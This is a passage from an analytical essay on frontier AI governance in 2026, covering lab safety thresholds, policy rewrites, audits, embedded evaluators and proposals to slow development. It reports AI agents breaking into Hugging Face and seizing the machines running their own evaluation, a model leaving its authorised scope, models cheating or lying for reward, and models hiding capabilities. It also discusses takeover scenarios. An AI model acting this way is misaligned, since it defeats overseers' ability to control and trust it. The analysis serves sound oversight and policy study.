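Anthropic's promises are more modest. It commits to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, which are security measures and safeguards against misuse. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. It also runs ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, but does not claim in its policy to have reached level 4. In August 2026, OpenAI described its improvements as a set of controls, including stronger encryption of weights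 and restricted network access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

### OpenAI's cyber levels in 2026

OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cyber capability are examples of such thresholds. A model reaches High if it removes an important obstacle to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them with little human direction.

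On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but applied the safeguards as a precaution. These included training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring and a programme that gave vetted security professionals fuller access.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its forthcoming model, Astra. It paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. By 18 August it had also interrupted some training, partly in response to the Hugging Face break-in. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said teams would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their training runs to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents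 hacked startup*.

OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI designed the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had met the Critical threshold. Two days later, it began a limited release of the model as GPT-6 Astra and reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. A Critical designation therefore required OpenAI to judge its safeguards sufficient, both during development and at release, but didn't require it to keep the model from the public.

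Just under seven months separated the two designations. The gap between the capabilities themselves may have been shorter, since GPT-5.3-Codex may not quite have reached High in February, and Astra may have had Critical abilities before OpenAI confirmed them. More worryingly, only 25 days passed between OpenAI's first public warning about Astra and the designation. OpenAI gained time to improve its safeguards by stopping work, which is much harder to do if rivals continue.

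Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows how long safeguard work can take. In February 2026, Anthropic set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, ways of tricking a model past its safeguards, that would match everyone in its public reward programme combined. The project took seven and a half months and finished on 6 October, nearly three months ahead of target. A project of that length, started when OpenAI declared High, would have finished about three weeks after OpenAI declared Critical. If progress had been twice as fast, it would have finished about four months after. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's project concerned biological and chemical weapons, but it shows why developers have to start work on the next level before a model reaches the current one.

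OpenAI's thresholds also failed to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not designated any model Critical at the time. Less capable agents did serious harm because of how they behaved and how poorly OpenAI had contained them. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. A capability threshold alone would not have caught this behaviour, so developers also need limits on how a model behaves.

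Anthropic likewise has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic responds with its ASL-3 protections, which include automated filters on requests and answers. A model crosses the higher threshold if it can replace one of the world's few leading specialists in a well-funded team developing a new weapon whose consequences could be at least comparable to COVID-19's. Anthropic then plans to extend the protections to more kinds of use and to advise governments on detection and response.

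Biology tests have been harder to interpret than cybersecurity tests, in which a model can attack a realistic system. Anthropic found that its biology tests could neither rule out nor prove a high risk, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026). Under a precautionary rule, such as the one OpenAI applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, a developer applies the safeguards despite this uncertainty, which sometimes means restricting a harmless model.

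### Rules that companies can rewrite

Critics object that companies can move the thresholds they are supposed to obey. Their main evidence is that Anthropic dropped a promise in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* recounts that the original 2023 policy said Anthropic might have to "temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

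Version 3.0 replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a model that crosses the automated research threshold and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It may resume without that argument once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every relevant competitor has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Anthropic doesn't promise to pause in the situation most people worry about, a close race in which at least one company is careless, though it says it would strongly consider doing so.

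Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed the ambiguity of its tests and a US political climate that made federal regulation unlikely.

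Two weeks before rewriting its policy, Anthropic concluded that its latest model had not crossed an automated research threshold, but acknowledged that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Under the old policy, such uncertainty could have obliged Anthropic to slow down, so the timing gives critics some reason for suspicion. The same difficulty also supports Anthropic's complaint that the thresholds were unclear.

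OpenAI has a similar exception. Since April 2025, its framework has allowed it to relax requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions narrow the exception, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

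The argument from competition is reasonable for a single company but leads to a poor result if every company follows it. If three companies each promise strict safeguards unless a rival abandons them, one defection could release the other two from their promises. Such promises could instead help companies cooperate, since each would know that the others would match its restraint, but the companies would need reliable information about one another's models and safeguards. Anthropic admits that it will often lack that information.

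In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly but argues that the company broke promises others had relied on. He thinks this will make future agreements between companies and governments harder. In a follow-up post, he calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also points out that if the policy's separate recommendations for the industry describe what it would take to keep catastrophic risk low, then a company that does less is, by its own account, doing too little.

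Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes fixed defects. For example, the 2024 version lengthened the interval between tests because hurried tests were poor, and an April 2026 revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews. Other changes are harder to judge. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied its ASL-3 security standard to a model, Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from the threats the standard had to protect against. It reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. This is plausible, but it would also have been convenient for a company under pressure to release a model.

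Rewriting a framework can also make its rules stricter. OpenAI is revising its framework because its models are reaching thresholds that largely date from 2023, and it has said it will apply tougher safeguards, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company lost computing power and weeks of training through its decisions in August, which no one outside it could have forced it to make. Voluntary thresholds can therefore change what a company does, but they are least dependable when the company would lose most by holding back a model.

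Those costs have grown. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), legal experts said that public investors' demands could affect decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, which gives it some power to resist those demands, but the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. At the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe and under human control. That promise is broader than the commitments to delay in the July policy, which still depend on what competitors do.

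## The view that governments must prepare before a sudden acceleration

Some researchers want governments to do most of their work on rapid AI progress before it begins, because a legislature may need years to pass a law, while a company can interrupt a training run at any time, as OpenAI did in August 2026. Chan and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in a September 2026 paper. The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Senior people at these companies are asking governments to supervise their industry more closely, although companies can also gain from rules they help to shape.

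Chan and colleagues think the possibility of an intelligence explosion is serious enough to prepare for, though they don't claim that one will happen. One reason is how quickly AI systems are taking on AI research. Anthropic reports that in August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. These figures are rough because they rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

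### Three harms and three priorities

The first harm Chan and colleagues expect is that dangerous capabilities would arrive faster than society could respond. This would be worse in biology than in computer security, where AI can speed up both the attack and the repair. In biology, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

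They also expect people to lose oversight of AI research. Researchers who no longer do the work themselves have fewer chances to notice a fault and may lose the skill to recognise one. A misaligned system could then tamper with its successor's training and pass on its own faults.

The third harm is the erosion of checks on power. For example, a country with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one. Rivals who saw this coming would have a reason to threaten or attack the country before it gained that advantage.

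Chan and colleagues also list reasons why the harm might be smaller. AI could surpass people in hacking and mathematics long before it surpasses them in general, which would give society more time. Experiments and supply chains could slow its effects, and AI could speed up safety research too. They think none of these is certain enough to justify waiting.

Their main argument for having measures ready beforehand is that lawmaking could be too slow once AI progress accelerates. In their rough model, progress reaches ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation. A legislature that started work on a two-year law on the day of full automation would still be debating it at that point.

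Chan and colleagues group these measures under three priorities:

- **Visibility.** Governments should find out how far companies have automated AI research and how fast it is moving.
- **Steering and constraint.** Governments should be able to set conditions for further development, such as a cap on capability gains, pause particular research workloads in data centres and direct more effort towards safety.
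- **Readiness to adapt.** Governments should write emergency plans, learn to use AI safely in their own work, and strengthen both public defences and checks on power.

To prepare for pausing a workload in a data centre, for example, officials and operators would have to agree who may order a pause, how the operator identifies the right workload, and what happens to everything else running on the same machines. They could then rehearse the procedure, so that only the decision to pause would be left for an emergency.

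Governments could also start steering AI development long before any emergency. They could offer tax incentives, computing power or prizes for safety research, and use advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product, such as a treatment for a neglected disease, if someone develops it. To lower the risk of war, countries could share incident reports and run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion.

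### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse illustrate how such a period might strain decision-making by imagining all the scientific, technical and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In their scenario, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts land on the moon in mid-1929. The United States starts the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and far riskier.

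People and their institutions can't speed up nearly as much as technology can. If they also thought and acted ten times as fast, history would simply take less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Official procedures also cause delays. In 2020, US regulators held a key meeting on a COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they had to give at least 15 days' public notice.

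MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect the fastest gains in fields like mathematics and computer science, and slower ones in drug development and particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments. Luuk's argument about experiments therefore limits their forecast without refuting it. Its importance depends on how many dangerous technologies need slow experiments. The comparison with the twentieth century shows what such rapid change would require of leaders, but it isn't evidence that the change will come.

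### Which problems can wait for better AI

Some people who expect superintelligence think alignment is the only problem worth working on now, because they believe nothing else will matter if it fails and an aligned AI can solve everything else if it succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. For example, if AI will soon make drug discovery much easier, there is less reason to fund a slow search today.

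MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that work on a problem can't wait if the problem will arrive before AI can help solve it. For example, a group inside a government or company might use moderately capable AI to seize power. That group would then control the more powerful AI that came later, so others couldn't use it to restore the balance of power. They expect this danger to arrive earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because AI could take over a country more easily with the help of people who already have power.

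Governments must also act early on a problem if the best opportunity to deal with it will soon pass. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may shape how many drones they build later. Treaties take years to negotiate, and people need years to learn about a subject. Voters and company boards choose leaders for several years at a time, so the people in charge during an intelligence explosion may take office well before it starts.

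Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows which country will win the race to superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the United States and China promising to respect each other's sovereignty and share its benefits, whoever develops it first. A guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of them, because each additional share adds less value than the one before.

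This opportunity shrinks as one country becomes more likely to win. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of power to a country grows with the square root of its share. A country with probability *p* of winning everything would then accept any guaranteed share above *p*². If two countries have even chances, each will accept anything over 25%, which leaves half of the total to bargain over. If the odds are 90% to 10%, the leader wants at least 81% and the other country at least 1%, which leaves 18%. Once one country has won, it has no reason to accept less than everything.

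Such a deal would also have to hold after one country had superintelligence, and it is hard to see who could force that country to keep its promise. The argument is stronger for rules within a country, where courts, elections and divided control of the armed forces already exist. Almost everyone in the United States might now support rules against one person or group taking over the government, but those most likely to gain from AI will have more reason to resist such rules later.

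### Signs that AI has taken over AI research

Safeguards that depend on evidence need information from inside AI companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Five come from experiments, two from staff surveys, three from daily operations and four from company records such as spending and staff numbers.

The metrics track both automation and the "oversight gap", which is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Suppose staff can properly check 1,000 pieces of AI-written code a week, 2% of pieces contain a serious fault, and staff catch every fault in the code they check. If AI writes 2,000 pieces a week, 20 faults go undetected. If it writes 10,000, 180 do. Even if better AI halves the fault rate to 1%, 90 faults go undetected, so the gap can widen while the AI becomes more reliable.

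Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider four metrics especially promising for confidential reports to governments.

| Metric | What it could show | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a training run | How much people still direct the research | Depends on what staff report |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Whether the work needs more oversight | Companies must define such attempts and be able to detect them |
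| Division of computing power between activities | Whether a company is running more AI workers internally | Companies need a way to classify their computing |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | Can also rise because a company buys more chips for other purposes |

They warn against relying on any single number. A rise in AI's use for major decisions would be more worrying if faults in AI-generated research were rising too. They also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research. Some figures are commercially sensitive, so governments might publish only industry totals.

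Outsiders already examine some evidence of this kind. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) assesses part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February. Anthropic had relied on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, and published only summaries of the results. Most readers of the report could not see the underlying material, but METR had seen some of it through other work with the company.

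A government will need more than additional data to know when to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that nobody has established which values of these metrics indicate too much risk. Some of the metrics also lag behind events, since a company can count the faults that escaped its checks only after it finds them. This leaves a serious gap in the plan to activate measures based on evidence. Anthropic's policy does have a threshold based on the pace of progress, but a company's staff could stop understanding much of the work before progress reached that pace.

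### Laws that miss internal deployment

Companies often give the AI they use internally more freedom than their public products have. Some of these models follow any instruction, and some can change the company's code or start training runs. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how laws and proposals from 2025 treat such systems. It finds that most of the rules follow the pattern of ordinary product regulation, in which a company develops a product, has it checked and then sells it. A company that uses AI to build better AI may never get to the stage of selling it.

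The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Probably covered when a company puts a system into service for its own use | Companies must assess risks from "extensive" internal use, which the law doesn't define | The same, for models that a company develops, deploys or runs at least partly in New York |
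| Regular information | A general safety framework, with detailed reports on a model only when it goes on the market | Confidential summaries of internal risks every quarter | The same, and developers must register every two years |
| Serious incidents | Report them at any stage of a model's life | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

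California also protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report problems. New York's law has no equivalent protection, but its register will at least let officials see which companies to watch.

None of these laws lets a regulator closely follow an internal system that is changing rapidly. A company might assess a model in January and then train it further every day in February. Each change could seem too small to report, even if together they made the model much more capable. The combined change would eventually appear in a quarterly summary, but if AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. The California and New York laws also require only summaries, and neither sets up an independent way to verify them.

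Kwon and Casper also note that regulators often need to know that a dangerous system exists before they can demand information about it, but the company may be the only one that knows. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let officials request code, training data and model weights. But its main penalty, a ban on deployment, would apply only when a model left the developer's custody, so a company could keep using a system internally.

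Congress may struggle to pass anything stronger. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks 60 of the 100 senators would probably support an AI bill after the November 2026 elections, enough to overcome a filibuster. To override a presidential veto, supporters would need 67 senators and 290 members of the House, and he doubts so many would now vote for strong rules. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protections, or for extra funding attached to bills the president can't easily veto.

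### Audits at four levels of assurance

A company's report is more credible if someone independent checks it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine a company's security, internal use of AI and decision-making, as well as its models. A model might pass every test and still be dangerous if, for example, the company stores its weights carelessly or managers ignore warnings.

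Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence an audit can give. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At level 2, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out that the company was deceiving them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so auditors can't provide the strongest assurance, which governments might want most during an intelligence explosion.

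Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. Automated monitoring would check for such changes, and auditors would return after an incident or major release. To protect auditors' independence, companies would disclose any financial ties to them and could not shop around for a lenient one. A separate body would oversee the auditors, as one already does for US financial auditors. Several contributors work for organisations that might carry out these audits, so they have relevant experience but also a stake in the proposal.

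### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Chan and colleagues would place auditors inside AI companies. This proposal also has a model in finance, where resident inspectors work inside large banks so they can see problems as they develop. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company as part of a wider plan to slow AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise.

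Six employees of the outside evaluator METR now work inside Anthropic, with company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

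Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

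OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to work against their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can't publish what it learns only from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

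These terms fall short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

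Staff may be reluctant to speak anyway, which would limit what evaluators can learn from them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

The comparison with banks also overstates what the evaluators can do. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks have teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Bank inspectors also have a regulator's legal powers, while METR and Apollo work under contracts with companies that choose their own evaluators.

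The White House accord of 29 September did little to change this. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It encourages each company to work with an external auditor or evaluator, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It may have helped to bring in OpenAI's four evaluators, since OpenAI cited it when announcing them. Governments can still sue under other laws. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit may punish a company for past failures, but it is a slow way for governments to discover that research is accelerating.

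### Checks on governments and companies

A government that automates its work depends less on officials and soldiers, who can now refuse an illegal order, resign or tell a journalist. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments require AI to follow the law and that they publish key information about how their own systems should behave. They also propose AI tools that help one branch of government check another. A legislature might use one to examine an agency's spending, or a court to review thousands of automated decisions.

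AI built to obey the law would be most useful when an order is clearly illegal, but it would be harder to design for an emergency decree whose legality is disputed. If the executive could tell the system what the law meant, the protection would fail when it was most needed. If the system decided for itself, it could mistakenly block an elected government. The system could refuse irreversible actions until a court had ruled, but the court would have to work quickly.

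*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which Chan and colleagues cite, describes three ways for a small group to gain power. Leaders could replace people with AI loyal only to them, developers could build systems with secret loyalties, or a few insiders could keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves. Under the paper's proposals, governments would set rules for their own use of AI, auditors would look for hidden loyalties, and several parties would have access to the most capable systems. Governments would also buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised company couldn't control them all.

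MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly want data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries. Wider access has its own risks, because a system that helps citizens detect government abuse might also help a criminal plan an attack. Giving courts, legislatures and selected civil society groups secure access would preserve some balance without releasing every capability to the public.

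### The risk of abuse

Governments could misuse the powers this view would give them. Officials might leak the trade secrets in companies' reports or favour one developer when they enforce a cap on capabilities. A government with the authority to stop work in data centres during an emergency might also declare emergencies too easily, or keep its powers after the danger had passed.

Chan and colleagues accept that such abuse is possible, but argue that policymakers have to weigh that risk and the delay to AI's benefits against the danger of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. They would place the heaviest reporting and auditing duties only on the companies with the most capable AI research systems, and would also strengthen checks on government use of AI. This is a reasonable reply, but they don't say who would decide that the evidence justified using an emergency power, or when that power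 would end.

These questions are worth settling early, before anyone knows which company or party will benefit, because legislators then have less reason to write rules that favour one of them. They could require two independent bodies to approve a pause, allow a court to review it and make it expire after a fixed period. Wiblin expects the next shocking AI incident to create far more political will, but also to bring in legislators who know little about the subject and a public that may want to punish AI companies. He therefore wants people to draft good legislation now. A government looking for an excuse to use the powers in that draft could take it up too, so the drafters would need to write the limits on those powers as carefully as the powers themselves.

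## The view that frontier development should be slowed or stopped

Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to slow AI development if necessary. Other researchers think a slowdown is already necessary because safety work is falling behind what the models can do. They disagree about how much to slow down, for how long, and whether China must agree first. The mildest proposals would let companies keep training better models, while the strictest would halt work on dangerous capabilities, possibly for decades.

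### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement with 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They warn that automated research could push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier together. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

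Some proposals ask for the option of slowing down, without saying that anyone should use it yet. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, makes the underlying argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. If there are realistic situations in which humanity survives only by holding AI back, then anyone who rules out ever doing so is in effect planning to die in those situations. This is a good argument for having the option, but it doesn't settle when to use it.

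In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US policy research group, find three claims behind the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and the option to slow down is a good response. They see substantial uncertainty and favour preparations that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, signed the letter but warned that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse.

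Some signatories soon went further. Pachocki, quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become widespread until companies had common safety standards.

### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment. Amodei saw little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because he couldn't see what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he thought studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models,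 however, misbehave in ways researchers can study.

Two developments changed his mind. AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

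His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Training would continue throughout, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

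An agreement between companies to slow down needs government help, because it may break competition law. Amodei wants at least a waiver, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, replies that companies can slow down without anyone's approval and that they are really asking the state to protect them from competition. He is right that a company can slow down alone, as OpenAI did in August, but its rivals can then carry on. His suspicion is a stronger objection to the specific terms of a deal. If each company could improve its models only at a fixed rate, the leaders would keep their advantage, whereas a ceiling on capability would let smaller companies catch up.

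In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Anthropic's strategy is to compete at the frontier while showing that careful practices can succeed, so that others copy them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that staying at the frontier also pushes Anthropic's rivals to race, which is not worth it if even Anthropic's standards are too low.

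### Christiano's argument for slowing down early

Paul Christiano, who in 2018 defined slow takeoff in terms of economic growth, gave the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke for himself. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that his most obvious forecasting mistake was to expect slower progress.

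In the lectures, Christiano warned of a high risk that AI takes over within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems with their own goals would control what happens on Earth and people could no longer stop them. He would put the chance at about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and a chance of takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He acknowledges that he has no quantitative model or set of similar events to calculate these figures from, so they show how worried he is more than how likely a takeover is.

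Christiano bases his concern on how developers train models. Training rewards high scores, and models increasingly cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents ended up in control of the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano thinks they went through most of the stages of an attempted takeover. But they did not treat people as obstacles or try to gain full control.

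He expects very fast progress partly because of AI's results in mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than were made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He accepts that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. A computer can often check a proof quickly, while an idea for training a better model may need a long and expensive experiment, so the comparison probably overstates how fast AI research could go.

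Christiano's main reason for slowing down early is security. Suppose a company builds a dangerous system, notices the danger and delays its release. If a foreign government steals the weights or the methods, that government can continue development with less caution, and the company may feel it can't keep waiting. He therefore wants companies to pause algorithmic progress, meaning work on better methods of building models, until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Such a pause could be long, since Nevo and colleagues expected protection against the most capable state hackers to take years of further investment.

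### Four ways to slow US companies

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe four rules the US government could impose. They call the proposals tentative, but think the government could start now with almost no preparation. They would introduce the simplest rule first, then move towards rules that are better but harder to run.

The simplest proposal is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. A regulator could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers. Lifland and colleagues see the ban as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume. A company could evade the ban by renting computing power to a friendly firm that did research on its behalf. It could also work out better methods on paper and stockpile chips,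 so that progress would speed up sharply when the ban ended.

Another option is to limit the share of computing power that goes into making models more capable. In Lifland and colleagues' example, a company must use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. If a company had been spending half of its computing power on other work, the rule would cut that amount to a tenth. But if the company's total computing power then tripled every year, the amount available for other work would return to its old level in just over two years (log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1). The regulator would have to keep adjusting the shares, and Lifland and colleagues want it to measure capabilities to guide those adjustments.

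Under this rule, auditors wouldn't have to distinguish safety research from capabilities work, which can be hard. They would check that the company had published all the code and results from the 25%, with limited exceptions. A company that passed off capabilities work as safety research would be giving that work to its rivals. However, the whole field would still advance if enough companies published useful methods as safety research.

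The measurements can also be gamed. Lifland and colleagues suggest a combined index of test scores, with some tests kept private so that companies can't train their models to pass them. Private tests address inflated scores, but a company under a limit on progress would want low scores. It could test a weaker version of its model, or the model itself might hide what it can do.

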